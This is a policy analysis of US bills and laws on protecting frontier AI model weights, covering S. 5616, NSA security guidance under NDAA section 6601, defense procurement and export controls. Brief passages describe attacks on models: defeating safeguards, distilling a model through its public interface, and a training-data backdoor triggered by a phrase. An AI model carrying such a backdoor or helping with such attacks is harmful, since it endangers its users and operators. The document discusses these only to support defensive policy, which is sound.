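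The bill is unclear about whether Larkfield must wait for the review to end before releasing a model. It requires a test and a notice before any release, and it forbids the release of a model that the under secretary has already prohibited. But it does not expressly forbid a company from releasing a model the day after sending the notice. The office or the secretary could perhaps have fixed this by regulation, since the bill lets the secretary set timelines. Without such a rule, a later prohibition might still force Larkfield to shut down access to a chatbot on its own servers, but it would come too late if Larkfield had already published the model's weights.

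The office would also have had trouble acting on what it learned after a review. A review begins when someone who wants to release a model sends a notice, and the bill has no procedure for reopening the review later if outsiders find a new way around the model's filters. British government testers defeated the safeguards of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent seven times before its release, which suggests that such discoveries are common.

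### Checks on customers

Under the bill, anyone who owned a data center capable of 10^20 operations per second would also have to report its location and owner, even if they never built a model. At that theoretical speed, a data center could complete 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

Sellers of advanced chips and providers of cloud computing would have to identify their foreign customers. At a minimum, they would record each customer's name, internet address and true owners, and where the customer would use the product. They would also have to report customers or transactions that could threaten national security. Hassan's press release mentions this duty only for cloud companies, but the bill applies it to chip sellers too.

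These checks might have exposed a foreign group renting computers to train a dangerous model or run a stolen one. But they would have been easy to avoid, because the bill counts any company organized under American law as a United States person, whoever owns it. A foreign government could set up a company in Delaware and buy computing power through it. A thief who only wanted to run a stolen model might not need to rent computers at all.

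### The duty to protect the weights

Section 7 requires the director of CISA, working with the NSA, NIST and the new office, to "develop or identify" cybersecurity standards that would safeguard model weights "and other sensitive information", which could include training methods. To save time, CISA could borrow from security advice that government agencies had already jointly published.

Section 8 requires every covered developer to implement the standards and report to the office on how it has done so. Section 5 requires the office to set up a reporting procedure and allows it to add ways of verifying the reports, so inspections would have been possible but not required. MIRI had asked for compulsory outside audits. Without them, the office might have had to rely on each company's own account of its security.

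These provisions would have created a new legal duty for private companies. It is hard to judge how demanding that duty would have been, because it depended almost entirely on standards that CISA had yet to write. The bill does not specify which attackers developers should be able to stop. CISA could have required something like RAND's SL3, which should keep out criminal and terrorist groups, or the far more expensive measures needed against a major power. It could also have chosen an existing standard for ordinary company networks. The bill's findings mention both terrorists and hostile states, and the NSA's involvement suggests concern about foreign intelligence services, but neither would have bound CISA.

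The bill also sets no deadline for CISA to write the security standards, although it gives the office a year to write its own. Developers could not violate the security standards until CISA issued them. The secretary of commerce could set timelines for developers to comply, but these would be of little use before then.

The bill also linked weapons capability to security less closely than its purpose suggests. A model's size and intended use determined whether the bill covered it, and every covered developer had the same duty to follow CISA's standards, so a poor test result would not have triggered stronger protection. Anthropic's own policy does tie security to weapons capability. CISA might have written stricter standards for more dangerous models, but the bill did not tell it to.

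The test could even have missed the danger from theft, because it measures whether a model produces harmful output with its safeguards in place. Larkfield's chatbot might pass because its filters work well, but those filters are on Larkfield's servers, so a thief who copied the weights would have the model without them. A better test would also examine the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did when it gave experts a version adapted not to refuse.

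It is also doubtful whether the duty would have reached a powerful model that a company never released, since the bill covers only models accessible to users in the United States. That limit fits poorly with the definition of "developer", which a person meets as soon as they take steps to start a training run. The sponsors may therefore have wanted the duty to begin early.

### Penalties and money

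The bill orders the under secretary to fine a developer up to $1 million for each day it fails to comply with the security standards. It sets no minimum, so the actual fine might have been small. The attorney general could also ask a federal court to order the company to comply.

The possible ten-year prison term applies only to someone who knowingly releases a model that the under secretary has prohibited. An executive whose careless security let a thief copy the weights would not risk prison under this bill. FedScoop reported that developers who broke the law would face criminal and civil penalties, without making this distinction. The Center for AI Policy understated the reach of the fines by describing them as a penalty for "known violations", when a company could owe a fine for a failure it had not noticed.

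Having its weights stolen would not in itself put a company in violation, so a company that had met the standards would owe nothing. This seems fair, because no standard can stop every attacker. But the bill does not require companies to report a theft to the government. That is a serious omission in a bill meant to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and hostile states, because the government would need to know quickly if one of them had a copy. CISA could have included a reporting requirement in its standards.

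The bill would have authorized $50 million, all of it for the office in Commerce. Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate law. CISA would have had to produce the security standards from its existing budget.

### What it would have meant for open-weight models

The bill counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, so a company that wanted to give away a covered model would have to test it, notify the office and accept the possibility of a ban. It is less clear whether the same rules apply to a company that sells access to a chatbot. The bill defines "deploy" as providing access to a model "outside the custody of the developer", and a hosted model arguably never leaves that custody. The sponsors surely meant to include hosted models, because the review would otherwise miss most of the products that people use.

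Open-weight developers would probably have found the review harder to pass, because they could not rely on filters running on their own servers. An under secretary who accepted MIRI's argument would have to judge the model as if it had no safeguards, and prohibit it if its raw capabilities were dangerous. Under the framework, she could have licensed the same model for vetted customers, but the bill mentions only a power to prohibit deployment. Partial approval would therefore have required interpreting the bill loosely, or banning the model and then considering a new application for a more limited release.

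Section 7 makes no exception for open-weight models, although standards for keeping weights secret make no sense once the developer has lawfully published the weights. Presumably CISA would have applied the standards only until release. The definition of a developer also includes anyone who fine-tunes a covered model, which means training it further for a particular use. A university laboratory that downloaded and adapted a covered model could then have the same duties as the company that built it, and face the same daily fines.

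The sponsors answered worries about overregulation by saying that the scope was narrow. Hassan's press release says the bill is limited to the most advanced models, "still yet to be developed", and the senators had used the same words about the framework. The bill also declares that new rules should not keep new companies out of the market. The sponsors' answer is convincing on the subjects that the office may test, but weaker on who would have to comply, because of the fine-tuning clause and because the customer checks apply to cloud companies of any size. The office could have exempted both groups, but exemptions written by Congress would have been more reliable.

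A ban on publishing weights might also have been challenged in court. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines laws that require government approval before a model is released, and finds that they could prevent the release of dangerous models but need careful design to survive legal challenges. It considers administrative law, the Fourteenth Amendment and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The study does not assess S. 5616. A developer would probably have argued that publishing weights is speech, and the government would have replied that it was regulating what the model can do. The duty to guard unpublished weights looks less vulnerable to that argument, since it does not stop anyone from publishing.

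### How supporters received the bill

Groups that favored AI regulation welcomed S. 5616. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, said it provided "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". He cited the 90-day limit and the supposed presumption of approval as friendly to business. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it the first comprehensive legislation he had seen on existential risks from AI.

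Green-Lowe underestimated the burden on developers. Ninety days is a long wait for a company whose competitors may release a better model in the meantime, and a prohibited model could stay off the market for most of a year while its developer went through a second review and an appeal. The security standards might also have been expensive, depending on what CISA chose. The burden may well have been justified to keep a dangerous model from a terrorist group, but that depends on the size of the danger, which his statement did not address.

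Both men were already looking to the next Congress. Romney had told Roll Call in June that his proposal was unlikely to pass in 2024, and the bill tracker in FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists the bill's introduction as the Senate's only action on it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a different proposal, which revived the power to block a release, added a duty of care for AI companies, and would override state AI laws.

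## What would the House bill have asked of the NSA, and what became law?

S. 5616 would have ordered private companies to protect their models. Five months after it lapsed, four members of the House proposed a much milder bill, which would have ordered the NSA to work out how to keep advanced AI from foreign spies and to share its advice with Congress and the companies.

The House bill was the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (H.R. 3919). Two Republicans, Darin LaHood and John Moolenaar, and two Democrats, Josh Gottheimer and Raja Krishnamoorthi, introduced it on June 11, 2025. The House Intelligence Committee put nearly the same text into a larger bill, and two senators wrote their own version. H.R. 3919 did not become law under its own name, but in December Congress enacted a much shorter version as section 6601 of the defense act.

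### The AI security playbook

H.R. 3919 would have had the NSA's AI Security Center write an "AI Security Playbook", a set of strategies for defending certain AI technologies from theft. The NSA's director would have chosen the technologies by judging which ones would gravely threaten national security if stolen. The bill's examples included systems that match human experts in CBRN matters or offensive hacking.

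The playbook had to start with weaknesses at developers and in large data centers, particularly those that don't arise in ordinary computer security. For example, an attacker can sometimes copy part of a model's ability without access to the weights, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The bill's definition of theft includes the "exploitation of public interfaces", which probably covers this technique. It also includes side-channel attacks, in which a spy works out a computer's secrets from clues such as its timing or power use.

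The NSA would then have identified what is most worth stealing, which meant models, their key components, and "core insights" into how to train, run and engineer advanced systems. A ranked list would have helped companies decide what to protect first, but it would also have helped thieves decide what to steal. The bill therefore allowed the NSA to put detailed methods and intelligence in a classified annex, as long as it also wrote general guidelines that it could give to companies.

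The remaining practical part was a set of strategies to detect, prevent and respond to cyberattacks on these technologies.

To prepare all this, the NSA would have had to read companies' security policies, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit places where developers build AI. It would have needed the companies' cooperation, because the bill gave it no power to demand documents or enter buildings. It would also have had to work with a federally funded research center that had already studied how to protect models from states. The bill does not name one, but RAND runs such centers, and its 2024 report on model weights closely matches the research described.

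The bill would have exempted these meetings from the federal law on advisory committees, which generally requires open meetings and public records. The exemption makes sense because a company is unlikely to describe its weak points in public. But it would also have made it harder for outsiders to tell how much the companies had shaped the advice.

### A hypothetical government project

The most unusual part of H.R. 3919 concerned the limits of what a private company can do. The bill would have directed the NSA to identify "the levels of security, if any" that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI, and to analyze what that involvement would look like. The NSA would also have had to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment, including how it would protect the weights, vet and clear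 staff, control access, counter espionage and plan for emergencies.

RAND thinks its highest security level, SL5, would probably require help from national security agencies, which suggests why this was worth asking. A company cannot, for example, search intelligence files to find out whether a foreign service has recruited a job applicant. If the best protection depends on powers that only the government has, someone needs to decide whether the government should use them for a private company, and on what terms.

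There is also a case for doing the study early, because secure buildings and security clearances take a long time to arrange. A government that began planning only after a serious theft would be too late to protect the stolen model.

The objections to an actual project are serious. It would give whoever runs the government much more control over a powerful technology. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens who might not get a clearance, so a developer that moved its work into a government facility could lose some of its best people. Research would probably also slow down. A written analysis could have set out these drawbacks, so they aren't a strong reason against one, but they may explain why some people would have been uneasy about Congress ordering it.

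Apparently expecting some unease, the sponsors added a clause under which nothing in the paragraph on security levels would authorize or require "any regulatory or enforcement action". The clause doesn't cover the hypothetical project or the rest of the playbook, but no other part of the bill gives the NSA power over companies either, so developers could have ignored the playbook.

### From the House committee to the Senate

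The House Intelligence Committee included the playbook as section 411 of its annual bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), or H.R. 5167, which it reported on November 28, 2025. The section kept the text of H.R. 3919 almost intact, including the hypothetical project, the weapons-capability definition and the clause on regulation. It gave the NSA more time and directed it to consult other agencies where appropriate, including the Commerce Department's export bureau and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also removed emergency planning from the list of subjects for the hypothetical project.

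Nine days before that report, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, had introduced the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 3202. Both sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation* calls the House bill its companion. Companion bills usually have the same or very similar text, but these two differ a good deal.

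The senators replaced the playbook with "security guidance" and dropped both the study of security levels and the hypothetical government project. They also dropped the clause ruling out regulation, presumably because it applied only to the study of security levels. They kept the House's definition of the technologies to protect, including its reference to CBRN matters.

They also made the practical advice more specific. The House version lists measures such as protecting weights, vetting staff and controlling network access as part of the hypothetical government project. S. 3202 moves those measures into the guidance for developers, who could have used them straight away. It also directs the NSA to prepare classified material for briefing service providers, which would have helped with threats too sensitive to describe in public.

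The Senate version adds sabotage, in which an attacker damages or secretly alters a system instead of copying it. For example, a hostile state might tamper with training data so that a model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase, then gives bad answers to the military staff who rely on it. To guard against this, a developer must check for changes to its data, software and weights as well as for copying. The bill also covers the AI supply chain, which includes the computers, data and software used to make a model, often supplied by other companies.

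Kelly and Young argued for the bill mainly on economic and military grounds. Kelly said AI increasingly powers defense, infrastructure and much of the economy, and Young said foreign adversaries were racing to steal it. Neither mentioned biological or chemical weapons in the announcement, although their bill referred to weapons capability in describing what needed protecting. The announcement also promised "contingency plans". The bill does not require these, but it does call for strategies to respond to attacks and recover from them.

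### The four versions compared

Congress enacted section 6601 on December 18, 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

| Subject | H.R. 3919 | H.R. 5167, section 411 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the NSA must write | Playbook | Playbook | Guidance | Guidance |
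| Threats | Theft | Theft | Theft and sabotage | Theft and sabotage |
| Attackers | States and other highly resourced actors | Same | Same | Hostile states only |
| What to protect | AI whose theft would gravely threaten national security, with CBRN skill as one example | Same | Same | AI technologies, with no definition |
| Mentions model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Studies when government must be involved | Yes | Yes | No | No |
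| Analyzes a government-run project | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Work with developers | Required | Required | Required | Optional |
| Progress report to Congress | 90 days | 180 days | 180 days | None |
| Final report to Congress | 270 days | One year | 365 days | None |
| Version for the public | Required | Required | Required | Not guaranteed |
| Clause ruling out regulation | Yes, for the study of security levels | Same | No | No |

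The enacted text is closer to the Senate bill than to the House bill. The act and the Senate bill both call, in nearly the same words, for strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover", a sequence also used in NIST's general cybersecurity advice. Both also refer to theft or sabotage and to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. But Young and Kelly introduced the Senate bill only 29 days before the president signed the act, when negotiations over the final text must have been well advanced. Their bill may have shaped section 6601, or both may have drawn on a draft that was already circulating.

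### What the law requires

Section 6601 amends the previous year's intelligence act to add a function to the AI Security Center's list, which is developing guidance to defend AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". One advantage over H.R. 3919, which ordered a single playbook, is that a standing function gives the center a reason to keep revising its advice as attackers improve. The law also expressly allows updates.

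The guidance must identify the weaknesses specific to advanced AI, and the parts of its supply chain or development that would help a hostile state make progress or compromise a system. It must also give strategies for dealing with cyberattacks by such a state. Model weights are clearly among the parts that would help a rival, so the NSA can cover them even though the word "weights" doesn't appear in the law.

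None of the versions put a duty on developers, so the missing definition would have decided only what the NSA should concentrate on. The earlier bills would have required the director to look for systems whose theft would pose a grave threat, with weapons skill as a leading example. Under section 6601, the NSA could write about AI in general without considering whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent.

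Congress also narrowed the list of attackers. The earlier bills covered states and "other highly resourced actors", which might include a wealthy criminal or terrorist group. The law mentions only hostile states. This does not fit the weapons argument well, because a model's help with weapons matters least to hostile states. In practice the loss is small, since a system that keeps out a state's hackers should keep out a terrorist group too. But a developer that cannot afford that much protection would benefit from advice on cheaper measures against weaker attackers, which the NSA has no obligation to provide.

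The law also gives the director more discretion over who sees the guidance. The director must "publish" it, but can decide which agencies, researchers and companies should receive it and whether to classify it. The NSA could probably comply by giving a classified document to a few companies. The House and Senate bills would both have required a public version of the final report.

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, keeps its weights in a rented data center. H.R. 3919 would have required the NSA to seek out prominent developers, so NSA staff might have visited Larkfield and noticed that the data center's maintenance contractors could reach the servers that hold the weights. The NSA could then have used the playbook to warn every developer about contractors, and the classified annex to describe a foreign service that recruits them. Under section 6601, the NSA may do the same if it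 wants to and Larkfield agrees. Larkfield would not have to change anything in either case.

Such advice can still have some legal effect later. A customer might write it into a contract, or a court might consider it in deciding whether a company was careless. Congress could also make it a requirement. S. 5616 would have let CISA adopt existing standards for protecting model weights, and NSA guidance would have been an obvious candidate. Good guidance would therefore make a future security requirement quicker to write.

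### No date for the guidance

If H.R. 3919's timetable had started on the day section 6601 became law, the NSA would have owed Congress a progress report by March 18, 2026, and a final report by September 14. Under the House committee's slower timetable, the final report would have been due on December 18. Section 6601 sets no deadline and requires no report, so the committees would have to ask the NSA about its progress.

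As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether the NSA has issued the guidance. The law allows the guidance to be classified, so the NSA could have issued it without publishing it. The agency had relevant experience, since its AI Security Center had joined CISA and allied governments in 2024 in publishing general advice on running AI systems securely. That advice was mainly for organizations that use AI, whereas the new guidance should help those that build it.

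Removing the deadline was probably the most damaging cut. Developers are making security decisions now, and advice that arrives in two years may describe attacks that companies have already suffered. A deadline would have given the intelligence committees grounds to complain if the work was late, though it would not have guaranteed that the work was good.

### Is there any record of why Congress cut the text?

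Congress passed the intelligence act as Division F of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The two intelligence committees negotiated the division and explained it in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The statement does not mention section 6601, the playbook or the hypothetical government project, but it discusses in detail section 6602, which covers intelligence agencies' own use of AI.

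Model weights appear once in the statement. The committees wanted intelligence agencies to examine the weights and training data of AI systems they were considering buying, to judge whether the systems were reliable. This has little to do with protecting weights from theft.

The committees also prepared a classified annex that describes the scope and intent of their actions in more detail. It might include the reasons for the cuts, or the negotiators might never have written them down. Under the statement, agencies are also to follow the directions in both committees' earlier reports. It would be hard to argue that this general instruction restores the playbook, since Congress had the House text and enacted something else.

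The Senate bill in November already lacked the study of government involvement, so at least two members of the Senate Intelligence Committee had been willing to proceed without it. That bill still had the weapons definition and the deadlines. The negotiators either removed them or chose a draft that had never contained them. They may have wanted to save the NSA work, or they may have thought a definition was unnecessary in a law that gives the agency a general function and leaves the details to its director, but both explanations are guesses.

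### The Defense Department as a customer

Sections 1512 and 1513 of the defense act, in its title on cyberspace, contain separate instructions about the AI that the Defense Department uses and buys. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarizes that title.

Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on securing the department's own AI systems against dangers such as tampering. Section 1513 directs the department to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it acquires and for the companies that develop or host that AI under contract. The framework covers technology including model weights, and risks including theft and disloyal insiders.

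This comes closer to a security duty than section 6601 does. A company that signs a contract with security terms has to meet them or risk losing the business, and one that falsely claims to have met them can face a fraud case. The department also has some leverage over the leading developers because in July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

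The rules apply only to companies that sell to the department, regardless of their models' weapons capability. A company that finds the terms too expensive can avoid them by giving up the contract.

It also matters which copies of the weights the department protects. A developer might run one copy of its model on a secure military network and many more in commercial data centers for other customers. If the contract covers only the military copy, a thief can get the same model by stealing one of the others. To prevent this, the terms would have to apply everywhere the developer keeps those weights, including the machines that run its public products. The law's wording seems broad enough for the department to try this, since the weights are the same in every copy. But a company would probably object that the department was using one contract to regulate its whole business, and the department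 might settle for less.

Procurement rules could therefore protect the weights of some frontier models if the department writes strict terms and the companies accept them, but the rules would not affect developers outside the defense market.

### The proposals for fiscal 2027

The Senate Intelligence Committee returned to the subject on May 20, 2026, when its chairman, Tom Cotton, reported the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), or S. 4615. The bill would give developers more help from the NSA but would not require them to secure their weights.

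Section 701 would create a three-year pilot program in which the AI Security Center shares intelligence about foreign threats with AI developers. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes these as frontier developers. The NSA might, for example, warn developers that foreign hackers had entered the network of a supplier they use, or share evidence that a foreign company was using an American model's public interface to copy its abilities. These warnings would be more specific and faster than general guidance can be.

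The information could also concern attempts by hostile countries to use American AI to "design or develop weapons systems", which brings weapons back into the text alongside propaganda, hacking and surveillance. The phrase includes both conventional and CBRN weapons, but it applies to hostile countries, so a terrorist group acting alone would not be covered.

The bill forbids the program from setting standards, requirements or best practices for developing or deploying AI. Taking part would not count as official approval of a company's product. Information companies give the government under the program would be exempt from public disclosure and would keep its trade secret protection. These terms should make companies more willing to admit break-ins, but would also keep the public from learning how often they happen.

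The program might leave out the companies that most need it. When choosing participants, the NSA could consider how good a company's security already is, whether it can protect classified information and whether it has staff with clearances. These criteria make sense because a leaked warning based on secret intelligence could expose a source. But a small developer with a powerful model and weak defenses might meet none of them and never learn that a foreign intelligence service was trying to steal its weights.

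Section 704 would have the center provide a secure place where outside researchers can study AI security and, if companies agree, test their models before release. The center would then share voluntary guidance for companies on threats to the models and on ways to stop foreign actors from using them for purposes including weapons development.

Section 704 has several drafting errors. It amends the same list of functions that section 6601 amended in 2025, but it seems to start from the older text. If Congress passed it unchanged, the list would have two items numbered 4, and the item on protecting AI from theft would wrongly refer to the new subsection on the research facility. The bill would also require the center to use resources provided under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress could easily correct these mistakes, but they suggest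 that the drafters reused an old proposal.

Section 710 of the bill would have the NSA's director evaluate whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process is good enough at identifying flaws in AI. When a government agency finds an unknown flaw in software, officials use this process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw secret for spying. A developer might well want to know the result before relying on the NSA's advice, since a flaw the agency kept for its own use could also let a foreign intelligence service in. An independent review would be more convincing, however, because the NSA has a strong interest in the process.

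The House Intelligence Committee approved its own bill in July. ExecutiveGov reported that the bill would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations. The government would then buy more from the companies whose model weights it wants to protect.

The annual defense bill is the most likely route for any of these provisions to become law, as it was in 2025. The House had passed its defense bill for fiscal 2027 by late July (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*), and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress does not appear to have enacted a final bill by early December 2026. If it does not do so before this Congress ends in January, S. 4615, H.R. 3919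 and S. 3202 will lapse, while section 6601 will remain in force.

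## Can export controls do the work of a security law?

While Congress considered these bills, the Commerce Department already had binding power over technology companies. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can forbid companies to send certain goods, software or technology abroad without a license, and violators risk civil and criminal penalties. The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 House bill, would have clearly extended this power to AI models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. It did not pass, but Commerce acted without it, issuing a rule on model weights in January 2025 and sending a letter in June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models.

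### What counts as an export

BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Under these rules, sending a controlled file to a server in another country is an export, just as shipping a machine is. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a "deemed export". As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, the law treats this as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing a controlled design to an Indian engineer who works in California without a green card may therefore require the same license as emailing it to Bangalore.

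Whether an export needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS usually sets these requirements in public rules, but it can also privately impose one on a company, with immediate effect, by sending an "is informed" letter. It can do this if, for example, an activity may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has used this authority fairly regularly to limit sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Export law therefore already covers activities linked to these weapons, but it does so based on what a particular buyer might do, while the AI bills start from what the model can do, whoever has it.

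Model weights fit the export rules fairly well, because anyone who receives the files has a working copy of the model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for this kind of law. But the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, and not object code, which computers run. Weights arguably resemble object code, since people can't read them either, so a company might argue that letting a foreign employee handle them is not an export. Harvard Law Review, however, considers access to weights probably a release of technology.

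The rules fit a hosted model much less well, because its customers never receive the weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and cloud companies have relied on those opinions since. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access too. The bill was still pending in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

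The regulations also exempt software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting redistribution. This may exempt some open-weight models, although many have licenses that forbid certain uses.

### What a license rule leaves undone

Suppose Commerce required Larkfield, the imaginary developer, to get a license before exporting its weights. Without one, Larkfield could not copy them to a data center in Singapore or let a foreign engineer open the files in its own office. To comply with the second restriction, it would need to know who can reach the weights and keep some people out, so the license requirement would produce some access control as a side effect.

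The rule would do little else for security. Larkfield could comply while keeping the weights on a badly protected server in Ohio that every American employee could use. It would not have to limit outgoing data, isolate its storage or watch for disloyal staff. A hacker who copied the weights would not apply for a license. He would already be committing a crime, and an extra penalty would hardly deter someone working for a foreign government.

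Commerce can come closer to imposing a security duty by attaching conditions to its permission. For example, it might approve the data center in Singapore only if Larkfield protects the weights there to a set standard. But that condition would not cover the copy in Ohio, and a Defense Department contract could leave the same gap.

### The ENFORCE Act

The *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (H.R. 8315, U.S. Congress, 2024) would have let the president require Americans to get a Commerce license before exporting a "covered artificial intelligence system". The term expressly included a system's weights, and the ability to help with CBRN weapons was one of the capabilities that would bring a system under the bill. Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on May 8, 2024. Two of his three original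 cosponsors, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, sponsored the NSA playbook bill a year later.

The bill made licensing optional, saying the president "may" require it. It would have required Commerce only to write a final definition of the covered systems within a year. A temporary definition would have applied until then, so the president could have acted at once.

The bill also covered more than exports. The president could have required a license for "other activities" that might support the design, development, use or operation of a covered system. For example, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024), Commerce could require leading American laboratories to carry out security checks before working with laboratories linked to the Chinese military.

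Read literally, "other activities" could also include training a covered model in the United States. The bill contains no security standard, but under this reading Commerce might have granted licenses only to developers that met a standard for protecting their weights, which would have been a real security duty. But McCaul described the bill only as a way to stop exports to China and cooperation with its government, and a court might well have doubted that Congress meant to license domestic research through an export law.

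The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act by 43 votes to 3 on May 22, 2024. Its chairman, Michael McCaul, argued in the committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024) that the Bureau of Industry and Security could stop the flow of advanced chips to China but lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems.

### Objections from open-source advocates and industry

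The day before the vote, the ACLU (2024) and three other civil liberties and technology groups warned the committee that the bill could let Commerce ban the publication of AI models online. Anything on the open internet is available abroad, so publishing a model there could count as exporting it. The exemption for published software might not help, because it requires no restrictions on further distribution, and some developers release models for research only or prohibit harmful uses. The groups asked Congress to tell BIS, in the bill or a committee report, to make sure the exemption covered open AI systems.

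A committee report might not have been enough, because the bill would have allowed license requirements even for items "not subject to control" under existing export law. These items include published software, so a president could probably have required a license for an open model even if it met the terms of the exemption.

The groups also raised the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, and the bill covered a model's source code along with its weights. The groups acknowledged a debate about whether weights alone are speech, and cited an earlier article by Rozenshtein arguing that they are not, because people don't use them to express ideas to each other. The same reasoning would help a company that wanted to treat weights as object code. If a court applied the First Amendment, the government would need evidence of the danger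 and a rule narrowly aimed at it. The groups doubted that it had either. The bill listed weapons capabilities only as examples, and the groups knew of no evidence beyond "speculative supposition" that AI added appreciably to the existing risks. Their view of the evidence was reasonable in May 2024 but is much harder to hold now, at least for cyberattacks.

The software industry opposed licensing for other reasons. SIIA's *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024), a letter from a trade association with nearly 400 members, argued that delays would help foreign competitors and that there was no agreed way to measure the risks the bill addressed. It also argued that licensing suits finished products, while AI models are "constantly learning and adapting". This last point is weak because a model's weights stay fixed until the developer releases an update, and Commerce could license a family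 of models instead of each version.

Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, told Axios (2024) that controls on closed models would hurt companies like OpenAI and help open-source developers like Meta. He also thought it would be too difficult to track where the software went. His first point assumed that the controls would not cover open models, while the ACLU feared that they would. The bill allowed either result because it let the president decide.

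McCaul told the committee that BIS could write controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models", but the bill as he introduced it contains no such exemption. *Various Measures*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's list of documents for the meeting, includes three amendments from Representative Darrell Issa, one of which would replace the whole text. It is unclear whether any of them protected open models. If none did, open-source developers had only Chairman McCaul's description of how Commerce would use its power to rely on.

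AIP's tracker of science legislation lists the committee's vote as the last action on the *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act*, which had seven Republican and four Democratic cosponsors. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and no member appears to have reintroduced it.

The committee has since taken up narrower measures. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that in April 2026 it approved a group of bills meant to keep American AI technology from China. One bill before the committee that spring, H.R. 8283, would put foreign entities that illicitly access American AI models under export controls and sanctions. The CBO (2026), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, expected the government to need five more employees and $35 million through 2031,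 partly to run online platforms for sharing signs of an attack. Unlike the ENFORCE Act, this bill addresses theft. It would punish the thief and warn other targets, but it would not require developers to protect their models better.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

In its last week, the Biden administration used existing law to do part of what the ENFORCE Act had proposed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* was mainly a rule about chips, but it also required a license, subject to exceptions, to send the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world, as Kelley Drye's client note *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explained.

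The rule exempted open-weight models, settling by regulation an issue that the ENFORCE Act had left open. It also set security conditions for storing controlled weights in riskier places abroad, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). This was the closest the federal government has come to a general security duty for private developers' weights. But like any export rule, it depended on where the weights went, so a developer that kept every copy in the United States would not have had to meet those conditions.

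Companies never had to comply with the AI diffusion rule. BIS announced it on January 13, 2025, and gave companies until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. More than a year later, Mayer Brown still described the rule as under a "non-enforcement policy", so Commerce may never have completed the repeal.

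### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was meant for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. It required a license before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would shut off both models for everyone.

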